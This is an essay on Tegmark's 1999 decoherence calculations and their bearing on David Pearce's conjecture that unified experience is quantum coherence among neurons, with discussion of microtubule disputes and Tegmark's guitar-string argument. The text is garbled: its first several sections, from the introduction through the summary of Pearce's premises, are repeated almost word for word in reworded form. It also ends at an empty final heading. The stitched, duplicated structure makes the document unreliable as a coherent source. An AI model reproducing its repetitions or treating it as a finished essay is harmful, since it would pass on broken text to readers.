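# Tegmark's decoherence objection to David Pearce's quantum account of phenomenal binding

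## The binding problem and Pearce's quantum answer

The British philosopher David Pearce conjectures that the unity of conscious experience consists in quantum coherence among neurons. In 1999 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such coherence would vanish in far less than a trillionth of a second, and concluded that the brain operates according to classical physics. Pearce accepts Tegmark's figures but disputes his conclusion, replying that a moment of consciousness may be that short. He says a sensitive enough interference experiment could settle the matter.

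Tegmark's paper, printed in 2000, responded to Roger Penrose, Henry Stapp and others who had proposed quantum theories of mind, not to Pearce, whose own theory was at most a hint at the time. BLTC Research's *Mind, Brain and the Quantum* (1996), Pearce's review of a book by the philosopher Michael Lockwood, mentions "warm quantum-coherent states", but the phrase is in brackets and may have been added later. In a 2016 postscript, Pearce says the review touched on the idea only incidentally. He outlined the theory, and already disputed Tegmark's conclusion, in *Quantum computing* (2010), the abstract of a talk at the biennial consciousness conference that the University of Arizona sponsors in Tucson. The long version, *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, dates from September 2014 and was updated in October 2016. Pearce (2016), in *Schrödinger’s Neurons*, presented the same argument in Tucson, where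 the audience included the philosopher David Chalmers, whose objections Pearce hopes to answer.

### The binding problem

When someone watches a red ball roll across a table, separate populations of neurons respond to its colour, shape and movement. (*Attribute Pair-Based Visual Recognition and Memory* uses the example of a falling red apple.) Yet the person sees a single rolling red ball, in a scene that includes the table. The binding problem is how these separately processed features combine into one object (local binding) and into one subject's experience (global binding).

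The term "binding problem" covers two different questions. The functional question, as stated in *Feature- and Face-Exchange illusions*, is how and under what conditions the brain combines the outputs of separate processes into a representation of an object, and how it maintains that representation over time and space. An answer would be a mechanism, such as attention or synchronised firing, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it. *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence* points to cases in which the brain gets the combination wrong and people see a colour paired with the wrong movement. These errors are hard to explain unless the brain has to do the pairing.

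Pearce wants to answer the phenomenal question, which would remain even if neuroscientists knew the whole mechanism. Why is there one experience of a red ball, rather than separate tiny experiences of red, roundness and motion? William James gave the classic illustration, which Chalmers quotes at length in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*. If twelve men each have one word of a sentence, and each thinks of his word as hard as he can, there will be no consciousness of the whole sentence anywhere.

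Pearce also cites two neurological deficits. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia cannot see motion. He imagines a grazing animal with both conditions facing a pride of lions. It sees only one lion, which is closer each time it looks, but it never sees the lion approach. The example shows that binding is useful, but it gives little evidence about what binding is made of, since any theory on which damage interrupts visual processing predicts such deficits. Akinetopsia also looks more like the loss of a feature than a failure to join features, and a patient with simultanagnosia is still a single subject, though one who sees less of the scene at once.

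### Superposition, entanglement and decoherence

Quantum mechanics allows an idealised neuron that can rest (R) or fire (F) to be in either state or in any superposition aR + bF, a weighted sum in which a and b are complex numbers. The squared sizes of a and b give the probabilities of finding the neuron resting or firing. Each weight also has an angle, called its phase. If the weights are equal in size and their phases differ by φ, a suitable measurement gives one of its two results with probability ½(1 + cos φ), so that result is certain when φ = 0 and impossible when φ = π. This effect is called interference. A neuron that was already either resting or firing, with nobody knowing which, would give that result half the time whichever state it was in. A superposition is therefore different from ignorance about a definite state, and Pearce relies heavily on this difference. Coherence is the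 preservation of the phase relation that makes interference possible.

If two neurons each have a state of their own, the pair is in a product state, (aR + bF)(cR + dF), which multiplies out to acRR + adRF + bcFR + bdFF. Some joint states do not have this form. For example, (RR + FF)/√2 has no RF or FR term, so ad and bc would both have to be zero while ac and bd were not, which is impossible. Such a state is entangled, meaning that the pair has a definite state but neither neuron has one by itself.

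Decoherence occurs when the neuron becomes entangled with its environment. The surrounding ions and water molecules end up in one state, X, if the neuron rests and in another, Y, if it fires, so the combined state becomes aRX + bFY. The probability in the interference measurement is now ½(1 + v cos φ), where v measures how alike X and Y are. As they diverge, v falls from 1 towards 0, and the neuron behaves as if it were already either resting or firing. The phase relation survives in the combined system of neuron and surroundings, but in practice nobody could recover it. The decoherence time is how long a given superposition lasts.

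### Pearce's premises

Pearce's argument has five premises.

1. Experience is unified. One subject sees a whole ball in a whole scene.
2. Physics describes the world completely, and there is no strong emergence, meaning no property of a whole that fails to follow, even in principle, from the underlying physics.
3. The intrinsic nature of the physical is experiential. The equations of physics describe structure and relations, and what has that structure is experience.
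4. Quantum mechanics holds without collapse. A superposition never jumps to one of its components; it only decoheres.
5. Separate classical neurons cannot form one subject, however well their firing is synchronised.

He concludes that binding is a coherent superposition of feature neurons, the neurons that respond to an edge, a colour or a motion.

Pearce uses "non-materialist physicalism" for the view that physics is complete and that the inner nature of what it describes is experiential. The argument goes back to Bertrand Russell and Arthur Eddington. Physics describes how charge or mass behaves, but not what it is in itself. One's own experience is the only piece of the world one knows from the inside, so the simplest guess is that the rest is of the same kind. This generalises from a single sample, and in *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience* (Vinding and Pearce, 2021), an interview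 by the philosopher Magnus Vinding, Pearce admits that he shares the intuition that it is false. The view removes the "hard problem" of why insentient matter should ever give rise to experience, but it makes binding more pressing. If experience is everywhere, Pearce has to explain why some 86 billion neurons make up a person rather than a "micro-experiential zombie", a collection of tiny experiences that has no experience as a whole.

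The premise about collapse ensures that superpositions of neurons occur in the brain, however briefly, so the only open question is whether they are noise or serve a function. Pearce follows the physicist Hugh Everett here, and he can point out that no experiment has found a departure from the Schrödinger equation. But part of his confidence comes from what Pearce (2016), in *David Pearce on the “Schrodinger’s Neurons Conjecture”*, calls "just a philosophical prejudice", tied to his ideas about why anything exists at all. His use of Everett is also unusual. Aaronson, in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, reports the view that nobody can really accept Everett without first accepting that a mind is a computational process, to be found in the evolving state of the universe. Pearce accepts Everett but rejects the computational view of mind, so he looks for minds in the coherence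 that precedes decoherence instead.

Pearce's argument depends mainly on the claim that classical neurons could not form a unified mind. "A pack of neurons isn't a mind," Pearce (2015) writes in an online answer, and his reasoning is close to James's point that pricking many people with pins at the same instant creates no giant sufferer. Synchrony is only separate events happening at once. This is a strong objection to the view that synchronised firing by itself explains phenomenal binding. However, the same reasoning may also undermine Pearce's own view that neurons are the "pixels" that need binding. A decohered neuron is an aggregate of molecules, so it could not have one experience of red or of an edge either. He says that electrode studies on awake patients confirm these micro-experiences, but such studies yield reports from whole patients, whose experience is already bound.

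### From unity to coherence

In the interview, Vinding summarizes the argument in four steps: (1) the mind is unitary; (2) mind and brain are one physical reality; (3) so there must be a unitary physical state that corresponds to the mind; and (4) only quantum coherent states qualify. Pearce answers, "1 to 4, yes!" Vinding then remarks that one could accept the first three steps and stay agnostic about coherence. That seems logically right to me, since the fourth step works by elimination and so depends on having considered every alternative.

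## The binding problem and Pearce's quantum answer

The philosopher David Pearce conjectures that the unity of conscious experience consists in quantum coherence among neurons. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 1999 that such coherence would vanish in far less than a trillionth of a second, and concluded that the brain works classically. Pearce accepts Tegmark's figures but rejects his conclusion, because he thinks a moment of consciousness may be that short. He says a sufficiently sensitive interference experiment could settle the question.

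Tegmark's paper, published in print in 2000, criticized the quantum theories of mind of Roger Penrose, Henry Stapp and others, not Pearce's, which was at most a hint at the time. BLTC Research's *Mind, Brain and the Quantum* (1996), Pearce's review of a book by the philosopher Michael Lockwood, mentions "warm quantum-coherent states" in a bracketed phrase that may be a later insertion, and Pearce says in a 2016 postscript that the review touched on the idea only incidentally. Pearce (2010), in *Quantum computing*, the abstract of a talk at the biennial consciousness conference that the University of Arizona sponsors in Tucson, outlined the theory and already disputed Tegmark's conclusion. The long version, Pearce's *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, dates from September 2014 and was updated in October 2016. Pearce (2016), in *Schrödinger’s Neurons*, presented the same argument in Tucson again,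 and the philosopher David Chalmers, whose objections Pearce hopes to answer, was in the audience.

### The binding problem

When a red ball rolls across a table, one population of neurons responds to its colour, another to its shape and another to its movement. *Attribute Pair-Based Visual Recognition and Memory* makes the same point with a falling red apple. Yet we see a single red ball rolling, as part of a scene that includes the table. The binding problem is the question of how the separate features come together, both into one object (local binding) and into the experience of one subject (global binding).

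The term "binding problem" covers two different questions. *Feature- and Face-Exchange illusions* states the functional question as how, and under what conditions, the brain combines the outputs of separate processes into a representation of an object, and how it maintains that representation over time and space. An answer would be a mechanism, such as attention or synchronised firing, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it. *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence* points to cases in which people see the wrong combinations of colour and movement, which are hard to explain unless the brain has to pair these features.

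Even if neuroscientists knew the whole mechanism, the phenomenal question Pearce wants to answer would remain: why is there one experience of a red ball, and not separate tiny experiences of red, roundness and motion? William James gave the classic illustration, which Chalmers quotes at length in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*. James imagines twelve men who are each given one word of a sentence and think of it as hard as they can. He says that there will be no consciousness of the whole sentence anywhere.

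Pearce also cites two neurological deficits. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia cannot see motion. He imagines a grazing animal with both conditions facing a pride of lions. It sees only one lion, which is closer at each look, but it never sees the lion approach. The example shows that binding is useful, but it provides little evidence about what binding is made of, since any theory on which damage interrupts visual processing would predict such deficits. Akinetopsia seems more like the loss of a feature than a failure to join features, and a patient with simultanagnosia is still a single subject who experiences a less detailed scene.

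### Superposition, entanglement and decoherence

In quantum mechanics, an idealised neuron that can rest (R) or fire (F) can also be in any superposition aR + bF, a weighted sum in which a and b are complex numbers. The squared sizes of a and b give the probabilities of finding the neuron resting or firing. Each weight also has a phase, which is an angle, and the difference φ between the two phases affects the results of other measurements. If the weights are equal in size, one such measurement gives one of its two results with probability ½(1 + cos φ), so that result is certain when φ = 0 and impossible when φ = 180°. This dependence on φ is called interference. A neuron that was already either resting or firing, but in an unknown state, would give that result half the time. A superposition is therefore different from ignorance about a definite state, and Pearce relies heavily on this difference.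 Coherence is the preservation of the phase relation that makes interference possible.

If two neurons each have a state of their own, the pair is in a product state, (aR + bF)(cR + dF), which multiplies out to acRR + adRF + bcFR + bdFF. Some joint states do not have this form. The state (RR + FF)/√2, for example, has no RF or FR terms, so ad and bc would both have to be zero while ac and bd were not, which is impossible. In an entangled state like this one, the pair has a definite state but neither neuron has one by itself.

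Decoherence happens when a system becomes entangled with its surroundings. The ions and water molecules around the neuron end up in state X if it rests and state Y if it fires, so the whole becomes aRX + bFY. The probability in the interference measurement becomes ½(1 + v cos φ), where v measures how alike X and Y are. As X and Y diverge, v falls from 1 towards 0, and the neuron comes to behave as if it were already either resting or firing. The phase relation still exists in the combined state of the neuron and its surroundings, but in practice nobody could recover it. The decoherence time is how long a given superposition lasts.

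### Pearce's premises

Pearce's argument has five premises.

1. Experience is unified. One subject sees a whole ball in a whole scene.
2. Physics describes the world completely, and there is no strong emergence, meaning no property of a whole that fails to follow, even in principle, from the underlying physics.
3. The intrinsic nature of the physical is experiential. The equations of physics describe structure and relations, and what has that structure is experience.
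4. Quantum mechanics holds without collapse. A superposition never jumps to one of its components; it only decoheres.
5. Separate classical neurons cannot form one subject, however closely they synchronise their firing.

He concludes that binding is a coherent superposition of feature neurons, the neurons that respond to an edge, a colour or a motion.

Pearce's non-materialist physicalism holds that physics is complete and that the inner nature of what it describes is experiential. The reasoning behind it goes back to Bertrand Russell and Arthur Eddington. Physics describes how charge or mass behaves, but not what it is in itself. One's own experience is the only part of the world one knows from the inside, so the simplest guess is that the rest is of the same kind. This generalises from a single sample, and in Vinding and Pearce (2021), *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*, an interview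 by the philosopher Magnus Vinding, Pearce admits to sharing the intuition that the conclusion is false. On this view, the "hard problem" of why insentient matter should ever give rise to experience no longer comes up, but binding becomes more pressing. If experience is everywhere, Pearce has to explain why some 86 billion neurons add up to a person and not to a "micro-experiential zombie", a collection of specks of experience that has no experience as a whole.

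The premise that the wave function never collapses ensures that superpositions of neurons occur in the brain, however briefly, and leaves open only whether they are noise or serve some function. Pearce follows the physicist Hugh Everett here, and no experiment has found a departure from the Schrödinger equation. But part of his confidence has weaker support. Pearce (2016), in *David Pearce on the “Schrodinger’s Neurons Conjecture”*, calls it "just a philosophical prejudice" that comes from his ideas about why anything exists at all. His use of Everett is also unusual. Aaronson, in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, reports the view that nobody can really accept Everett without first accepting that a mind is a computational process somewhere in the evolving state of the universe. Pearce accepts Everett but rejects the computational view of mind, so he locates minds in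 the coherence that precedes decoherence instead.

Pearce's argument depends mostly on his claim about classical neurons. "A pack of neurons isn't a mind," Pearce (2015) writes in an online answer, and his reasoning is close to James's. Pricking many people with pins at the same instant does not create one giant sufferer, and synchronised firing is likewise only separate events happening at once. This is a strong objection to the view that synchrony alone explains phenomenal binding, but it may also count against Pearce's own account. A decohered neuron is an aggregate of molecules, so by the same reasoning it cannot have one experience of red or of an edge, yet Pearce treats neurons as the "pixels" that need binding. He says that electrode studies on awake patients confirm these micro-experiences, but such studies rely on reports from whole patients, whose experience is already unified.

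### From unity to coherence

In an interview with Pearce, Vinding summarizes the argument in four steps: the mind is unitary; mind and brain are one physical reality; so some unitary physical state must correspond to the mind; and only quantum coherent states qualify. Pearce answers, "1 to 4, yes!" Vinding later notes that one could accept the first three steps and stay agnostic about the last. The last step works by elimination, so its strength depends on the case against the alternatives.

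One rival is dualism of the kind Chalmers has defended, on which experience is something additional to the physical world, connected to it by laws of its own. Pearce says that if binding has neither a classical nor a quantum explanation, "dualism seems unavoidable". His argument therefore excludes dualism only by assuming that physics is complete. A reader who is more confident that brains decohere too fast than that physics is complete can reject that assumption and accept dualism instead. The drawback, as Chalmers concedes for related views, is that experience then seems to have no causal role.

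Electromagnetic-field theories are harder to dismiss on Pearce's terms, because they need no dualism. Like Pearce, *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia* criticizes standard neuroscience for not explaining well how separate circuits support a unified image. A field at least spreads continuously across the gaps between neurons. Vinding asked Pearce why synchronous fields would not be enough. Pearce replied that the field of an incoherent light source, whose amplitude and phase vary at random, is not a mind. This does not answer Vinding's question, which was about synchronous fields. Pearce could have said that a classical field is only a collection of values at separate points, but then he would need to argue that continuity is the wrong kind of unity.

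Others deny that there is anything to explain. Pearce has little patience with those who deny consciousness itself, and he concedes that his conjecture may interest only people who already take the binding problem seriously. A milder doubt comes from experimental research. *Attribute Pair-Based Visual Recognition and Memory* notes that the evidence for feature binding does not directly support unified representations of all an object's attributes. The brain may bind a ball's colour to its shape and its colour to its motion without ever combining all three. That would change the problem but not remove it, since even a bound pair is one experience of two features.

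Even if the rival accounts fail, Pearce still has to explain why a coherent state should count as one experience. His answer to Vinding is that superpositions are individual states, not classical aggregates. This answer has some merit, since in entanglement, which is established physics, a whole has a definite state and its parts do not. Chalmers, who calls the general idea "quantum holism", puts it among the approaches most worth exploring.

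Pearce mostly speaks of superposition, but the unity would have to come from entanglement. A superposition adds alternative states of one system, whereas the states of different neurons combine by multiplication, as in the example of the pair. When the ball looks red, round and moving, the colour, shape and motion neurons all fire, and their joint state, FFF, is a plain product state. Putting each neuron into its own superposition would give another product state, with no more unity than before. So the conjecture must mean an entangled sum of several joint firing patterns. Pearce does not specify which patterns enter the sum, or why the sum should feel like a red ball rather than a blend of a ball and something else.

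Pearce must also explain where one subject ends. He grants that entanglement is pervasive and that, on his premises, the whole multiverse is a single superposition, though not a mind. Coherence within the brain must then be what distinguishes a mind, and coherence fades by degrees. He accepts this and describes decoherence as progressive unbinding. A subject can therefore be unified to a greater or lesser degree, which fits poorly with the plain unity of experience he began from.

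### Chalmers's structural mismatch

Chalmers raises a different objection to views that give the physical an experiential inner nature. If experience is what has the structure physics describes, then tiny experiences must share the structure of the smallest physical things. If these make up a person's experience as small physical things make up a brain, the person's experience must share the brain's structure. But it doesn't seem to, since a visual field has a layout of coloured shapes, and nothing in the arrangement of brain tissue looks much like it.

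Pearce answers that the mismatch may come from our instruments, which measure brain activity over milliseconds. Over femtoseconds (quadrillionths of a second), what looks like the synchronous firing of separate neurons might be a succession of coherent superpositions. He predicts a "perfect structural match", in which the neurons in superposition are exactly those that represent the object the person sees.

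Better time resolution could reveal superpositions that present methods miss, but it probably would not answer Chalmers's objection. He raises it against quantum states too, because the quantum state of a brain-sized system is also structured quite differently from experience. Pearce predicts which neurons take part, but even a correct list of neurons would not explain why their joint state should have the geometry of a visual field, which is what Chalmers asks. In his 2016 postscript, Pearce places the match with experience in Hilbert space, the abstract space of quantum states, but concedes that nobody has a "Rosetta Stone" for reading experiences off the equations. Chalmers thinks the most promising match is with the information the brain represents. Pearce can hardly adopt that view, since classical neurons can carry the same information.

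### The contrast with Penrose and Hameroff

Pearce's conjecture is easily confused with the best-known quantum theory of consciousness, "orchestrated objective reduction" (Orch OR), by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. Hameroff (2011), in *Clarifying the Tubulin bit/qubit*, locates quantum computation in microtubules, protein lattices inside neurons, whose component proteins act as bits and, for a time, as superpositions of both bit values. In Orch OR, the superposition ends in a physical collapse that Penrose connects with gravity, and conscious moments accompany these collapses. The theory requires an addition to known physics, and it requires coherence to last until the collapse, which by its own estimates can take tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

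For Pearce, the superposition itself is the experience, and there is no collapse. In notes on the BLTC Research site, he says he is proposing no new principle of physics, only a new significance for an effect that most physicists would consider too short-lived to matter. He already holds that the world is made of experience, so he uses quantum coherence only to explain why experience comes in unified wholes, not why consciousness exists at all. His superpositions must span many whole neurons, which is a stronger requirement than Penrose and Hameroff's because the larger a superposition is, the faster its surroundings decohere it.

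## Tegmark's calculation of how fast neurons decohere

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long two kinds of superposition could last in the brain. In one, a neuron is both firing and resting. In the other, an electrical excitation is in two places at once along a microtubule. Pearce's conjecture concerns whole neurons, so the neuron calculation is the relevant one.

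### From one neuron to a million ions

A resting neuron pumps out sodium ions, which keeps its interior at about −0.07 volts relative to the fluid outside. When it fires, channels in its membrane open, sodium ions rush in, and the voltage rises to about +0.03 volts. A neuron in a superposition of firing and resting must therefore have sodium ions in a superposition of two positions about 10 nanometres apart, one inside the membrane and one outside.

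Tegmark finds the number of ions from the charge needed to change the voltage. The axon, the fibre that carries the signal, has length L and diameter d, and a fraction f of its surface is bare of insulation, so the active area is πdLf. To change the voltage across a membrane of thickness h from U₀ to U₁, a charge of ε₀(U₁ − U₀)/h must cross each unit of area, where ε₀ is the electric constant. Dividing the total by the charge q of one ion gives

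N = πdLf · ε₀(U₁ − U₀) / (qh).

Tegmark uses d = 10 micrometres, L = 10 centimetres, f = 0.001, h = 8 nanometres and a change of 0.1 volts. These values give an active area of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ square metres and an N of about two million. He rounds N to a million, since other realistic values could change it by a few orders of magnitude.

### Why one collision is enough

Water molecules and other ions constantly collide with the sodium ions. A collision destroys the superposition if the particle that bounces off ends up in a clearly different state depending on which side of the membrane the sodium ion was on. Roughly, this happens when the sodium ion's two positions are further apart than the particle's quantum wavelength, λ. At body temperature, λ is about 0.03 nanometres for a sodium ion or a water molecule, some 300 times smaller than the distance between the two positions.

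In Tegmark's formula, collisions at a rate Λ reduce the coherence between two positions a distance s apart by the factor

exp[−Λt(1 − e^(−s²/2λ²))].

When s is much larger than λ, the inner exponential is nearly zero and the factor is e^(−Λt), so coherence lasts about as long as the average wait for one collision. When s is much smaller than λ, each collision reveals very little and coherence lasts longer. The second case matters in the dispute about microtubules.

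For a single ion the time is about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. But the neuron's million ions are in one joint superposition of all being inside and all being outside, so a collision with any of them reveals whether the rest are inside or outside. The first collision comes a million times sooner than for one ion, so the decoherence time is 1/(NΛ), or about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. The same reasoning applies to superpositions of groups of neurons, which Pearce's account needs. If the alternatives in a superposition differed in whether a thousand neurons fired, N would be a billion and the time would be about 10⁻²³ seconds.

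Ions that never collide with the sodium also cause decoherence. The electric force on a nearby ion depends slightly on which side of the membrane the sodium is on, so the nearby ion picks up a different momentum in each case. Tegmark calculates a decoherence time of 10⁻¹⁹ seconds from this effect. He applies the same formula to microtubules, where the excitation is a "kink" in the electrical polarisation that carries about a thousand units of charge. The nearest outside ion is about 26 nanometres away, compared with about 2 nanometres for the neuron, and he gets a decoherence time of 10⁻¹³ seconds.

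| In superposition | Cause of decoherence | Decoherence time | Dynamical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, firing and resting | Collisions with ions | 10⁻²⁰ s | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ s |
| Neuron, firing and resting | Collisions with water | 10⁻²⁰ s | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ s |
| Neuron, firing and resting | Forces on nearby ions | 10⁻¹⁹ s | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ s |
| Microtubule kink, in two places | Forces on distant ions | 10⁻¹³ s | 5 × 10⁻⁷ s |

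Tegmark left out several other causes of decoherence, such as chloride ions and the forces on sodium ions as they cross the membrane. The quantum physicists Wiseman and Eisert call his estimates conservative in their sceptical review, *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007).

Pearce often describes these times as "sub-femtosecond". This is true but imprecise for neurons, whose figures are ten thousand to a hundred thousand times shorter than a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). The microtubule figure is a hundred times longer than a femtosecond, so the description doesn't fit it.

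### When a system counts as classical

Tegmark compares the decoherence time with the dynamical time, the time a system takes to change noticeably on its own. He calls a system quantum if its superpositions last much longer than the dynamical time, because they can then affect what it does next. He calls it classical if they vanish much sooner, unless it loses energy so fast that its surroundings dominate its behaviour.

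By this criterion, a firing neuron is classical by at least fifteen orders of magnitude. The kink takes about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds to cross a short microtubule, so it is classical by more than six orders of magnitude. Even a hypothetical neuron that fired by moving a single ion would be classical by ten orders of magnitude. Tegmark concludes that researchers can simulate the brain with ordinary neural networks, adding some randomness if necessary.

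Tegmark suspects that those who thought parts of the brain were isolated enough for quantum effects had confused decoherence with loss of energy. When a water molecule bounces off a much heavier grain, it carries away a tiny fraction of the grain's momentum but nearly all the information about where the grain is. A system can therefore keep almost all its energy and still lose its coherence immediately.

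The criterion concerns what superpositions can do, and it strongly supports the claim that the brain doesn't compute with superpositions of firing neurons. It leaves open whether a superposition too brief to affect any neuron's firing could still be an experience, which is the possibility Pearce relies on.

### Disputes over the figures

Most of the criticism concerns microtubules. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, object that Tegmark analysed a superposition that nobody had proposed. His kink is in two places at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of the tube. In Penrose and Hameroff's Orch OR, a protein is in a superposition of two shapes, and its atomic nuclei shift by only about 10⁻¹⁵ metres. A difference that small has hardly any effect on the surroundings. Hagan and colleagues also replace the kink's net charge with the protein's weaker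 dipole field and account for water weakening electric forces. They calculate a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. If gel and ordered water shield whole bundles of microtubules, their estimate rises to 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, which is about as long as Orch OR originally required.

They also point out that coherence times in Tegmark's formula shrink towards zero as the temperature approaches absolute zero, although cooling usually protects coherence. But the formula assumes that ions are moving thermally in a liquid, which is reasonable at 37°C and wrong for a frozen solid. So the objection probably shows only that the formula doesn't apply at low temperatures.

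Later work has not settled the microtubule figure. Salari, Moradi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantum Decoherence Timescales for Ionic Superposition States in Ion Channels*, list estimates from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹ seconds. Orch OR also now requires shorter coherence times. According to *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, 10⁻⁷ seconds would be enough if the theory's collapse events happened ten million times a second. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a recent review, considers 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ seconds reasonable and cites an experiment in which a quantum state in a microtubule lasted 10⁻⁸ seconds. The review gives Tegmark's separation as 10⁻¹⁸ metres, which is wrong by more than ten orders of magnitude. Another review, *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, notes that nobody has demonstrated quantum processing in the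 microtubules of a living organism.

Penrose and Hameroff need one of the longer figures to be right, because their superpositions have to survive until they collapse. *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (2025), which is sympathetic to quantum computing in microtubules, concedes that a few hundred femtoseconds would be too short for such computing. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* calls for direct measurements and accepts that a result below 10⁻¹³ seconds would effectively rule out any functional role.

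Salari and colleagues did their own calculation for ion channels, the pores through which ions cross the membrane. In the narrowest part of a potassium channel, ions sit at sites only 0.3 nanometres apart. Using simulated speeds for the surrounding atoms, they get a decoherence time of about 10⁻¹² seconds, which they describe as 10 to 100 million times longer than Tegmark's. Most of that difference arises because their figure is for an ion in a single channel, while Tegmark's is for a million ions together. Their time is only about a hundred times longer than his single-ion figure of 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and with a million ions it would also shrink to about 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. They agree that even 10⁻¹² seconds is too short for cognition, though they think coherence that brief might leave traces in how the channel behaves.

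Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, argues that Tegmark wrongly treated each random push from the surroundings as independent of the last. In a real fluid the pushes stay correlated for some time τ_c, so coherence decays slowly at first, in proportion to t². Dewan derives a decoherence time of √(τ_T τ_c), where τ_T is Tegmark's value. This approaches zero as τ_c approaches zero, not τ_T as Dewan says, so the formula can hold only when τ_c is much longer than τ_T, as it is for a neuron. With Dewan's values of τ_c for water, 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ seconds, the collision figure rises from 10⁻²⁰ to roughly 10⁻¹⁷ seconds, still far below a femtosecond.

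Dewan accepts that superpositions of neurons remain irrelevant to the brain's dynamics but thinks that superpositions in microtubules may matter. The claim about microtubules seems doubtful, because Tegmark's microtubule figure comes from his formula for distant ions, in which coherence already decays in proportion to t².

Coherence can last longer if something other than neurons is in superposition. *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) reports the physicist Matthew Fisher's estimates that the nuclear spins of phosphorus atoms stay coherent for about one second in solution and 10⁵ seconds inside a particular calcium phosphate cluster. (The paper also argues that the debate should count rounds of interaction with the surroundings instead of seconds, but it offers no longer-lived superposition of neurons.) Tegmark had anticipated such proposals. He argues that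 if different experiences correspond to different patterns of firing, then any long-lived quantum system must interact with neurons to produce an experience, and it decoheres as soon as it does.

None of these results supports a superposition of whole neurons. Hagan and colleagues agree with Tegmark that superpositions of firing and resting are unlikely, and say that no quantum theory of the time used them. Their longer decoherence times depend on tiny separations and good shielding, but a neuron fires by moving about a million ions some 10 nanometres through salty water. Coherent microtubules also would not make the neurons that contain them coherent with one another. Wiseman and Eisert make a similar point about quantum computers, which gain nothing from coherence within their parts if the parts are not coherent with one another.

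Pearce doesn't need longer times either, since he accepts Tegmark's figures, and he says that his conjecture doesn't depend on the molecular details.

### The guitar string

Near the end of the 1999 paper, Tegmark gives a second objection that doesn't depend on these figures. Stapp and others had turned to quantum coherence partly because consciousness feels like one thing, although no single part of the brain contains it. Tegmark replies that classical physics has plenty of wholes that are spread out in space, and he feels "there is no binding problem".

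His example is a guitar string. One can describe a string of length L by giving its displacement y at each point x, in which case every point pulls on its neighbours. One can also write the same motion as a sum of waves,

y(x, t) = A₁(t) sin(πx/L) + A₂(t) sin(2πx/L) + …

In an ideal string, each A changes independently of the others, like a separate pendulum, but calculating it requires the displacement at every point. The change of variables therefore replaces many interacting pieces with a few independent quantities, each describing the whole string. Tegmark suggests that thoughts are similar patterns of activity across the brain, though far more complex and not simply additive.

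In his essay, Pearce answers a closely related argument about video games. A character on a screen looks like a single thing even though the computer contains only ordinary circuits, so perhaps the mind needs no special physics either. Pearce replies that the screen contains only separate pixels, and that only the player's mind unifies them into a character. One could similarly say that the string is only separate parts moving in a coordinated way, which a physicist treats as one wave for convenience.

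Hagan and colleagues reply that the guitar string's vibration looks non-local only to an observer who cannot follow the forces as they travel along the string. This is wrong for an ideal string, because the change of variables from points to waves is exact however closely one looks. But they also call the string a "fictional" aggregate, and that objection still holds. The descriptions by points and by waves are equally correct, and classical physics doesn't make either of them the real one.

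Tegmark assumes that behaving as a unit is enough for a pattern to be experienced as one. This can't be the full explanation, because a guitar string's vibration is clearly non-local and presumably nothing feels it. He would need some further condition that thoughts meet and guitar strings don't. Pearce assumes that the player's mind is not itself a pattern like the ones he sees on the screen. If it were, there could be unity without quantum coherence. His reply therefore shows that some patterns depend on an observer for their unity. To show that all classical patterns do, he needs the separate argument that classical neurons cannot form one subject.

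Tegmark and Pearce both quote William James's line that "the only realities are the separate molecules, or at most cells". Tegmark treats it as a worry, which he answers with the example of the guitar string. Pearce concludes that, since unified minds exist, the separate molecules and cells must be the fiction.

### Tegmark's later view of unity

In *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, Tegmark (2014) says a theory of consciousness has to account for unity. He adopts the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's principle that a conscious system cannot consist of nearly independent parts, because each part would then be a separate conscious entity. Tegmark considers this "rather obvious" if experience is unified. The guitar string lacked a condition of this sort, which he combines with others, such as the ability to store and process a lot of information.

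Tegmark measures integration by dividing a system in two and calculating how many bits of information each part carries about the other, using the division that makes this number smallest. A standard model of a memory network with as many neurons as the brain has at most 37 bits of integrated information, which seems far too little for a conscious experience. The limit is even lower in quantum mechanics, which allows many more ways of dividing a system because one can first change variables. Tegmark finds that no quantum state has more than about a quarter of a bit. An entangled pair such as (RR + FF)/√2 has none, since it is a product state in suitable variables. He concludes that integration of the state is not enough, and adds that the system's processing must be integrated too.

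This result is awkward for Pearce, who treats a coherent state as a unit in its own right. Whether a state is entangled depends on what we count as its parts. Pearce can reply that neurons are the natural parts because they are separate in space and interact locally. He would then have to explain why experience depends on that division.

It also poses a problem for Tegmark's earlier argument. In 1999 he changed variables to turn the pieces of a string into a whole, but the same technique can split an apparent whole into independent pieces. In 2014 he asked why we perceive a world divided in ordinary space rather than in the wave variables he had used for the string, and he left the question unanswered.

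In the 2014 paper, Tegmark still says that superpositions of firing neurons vanish much faster than anyone can think. In a shorter *New Scientist* article with the same title, Tegmark (2014) says that two separate computers or brains cannot form a single consciousness. This sounds close to Pearce's view, but Tegmark's reason is that their information processing is not integrated, and he allows that a highly integrated computer would be conscious.

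## Pearce's reply that each conscious moment is extremely short

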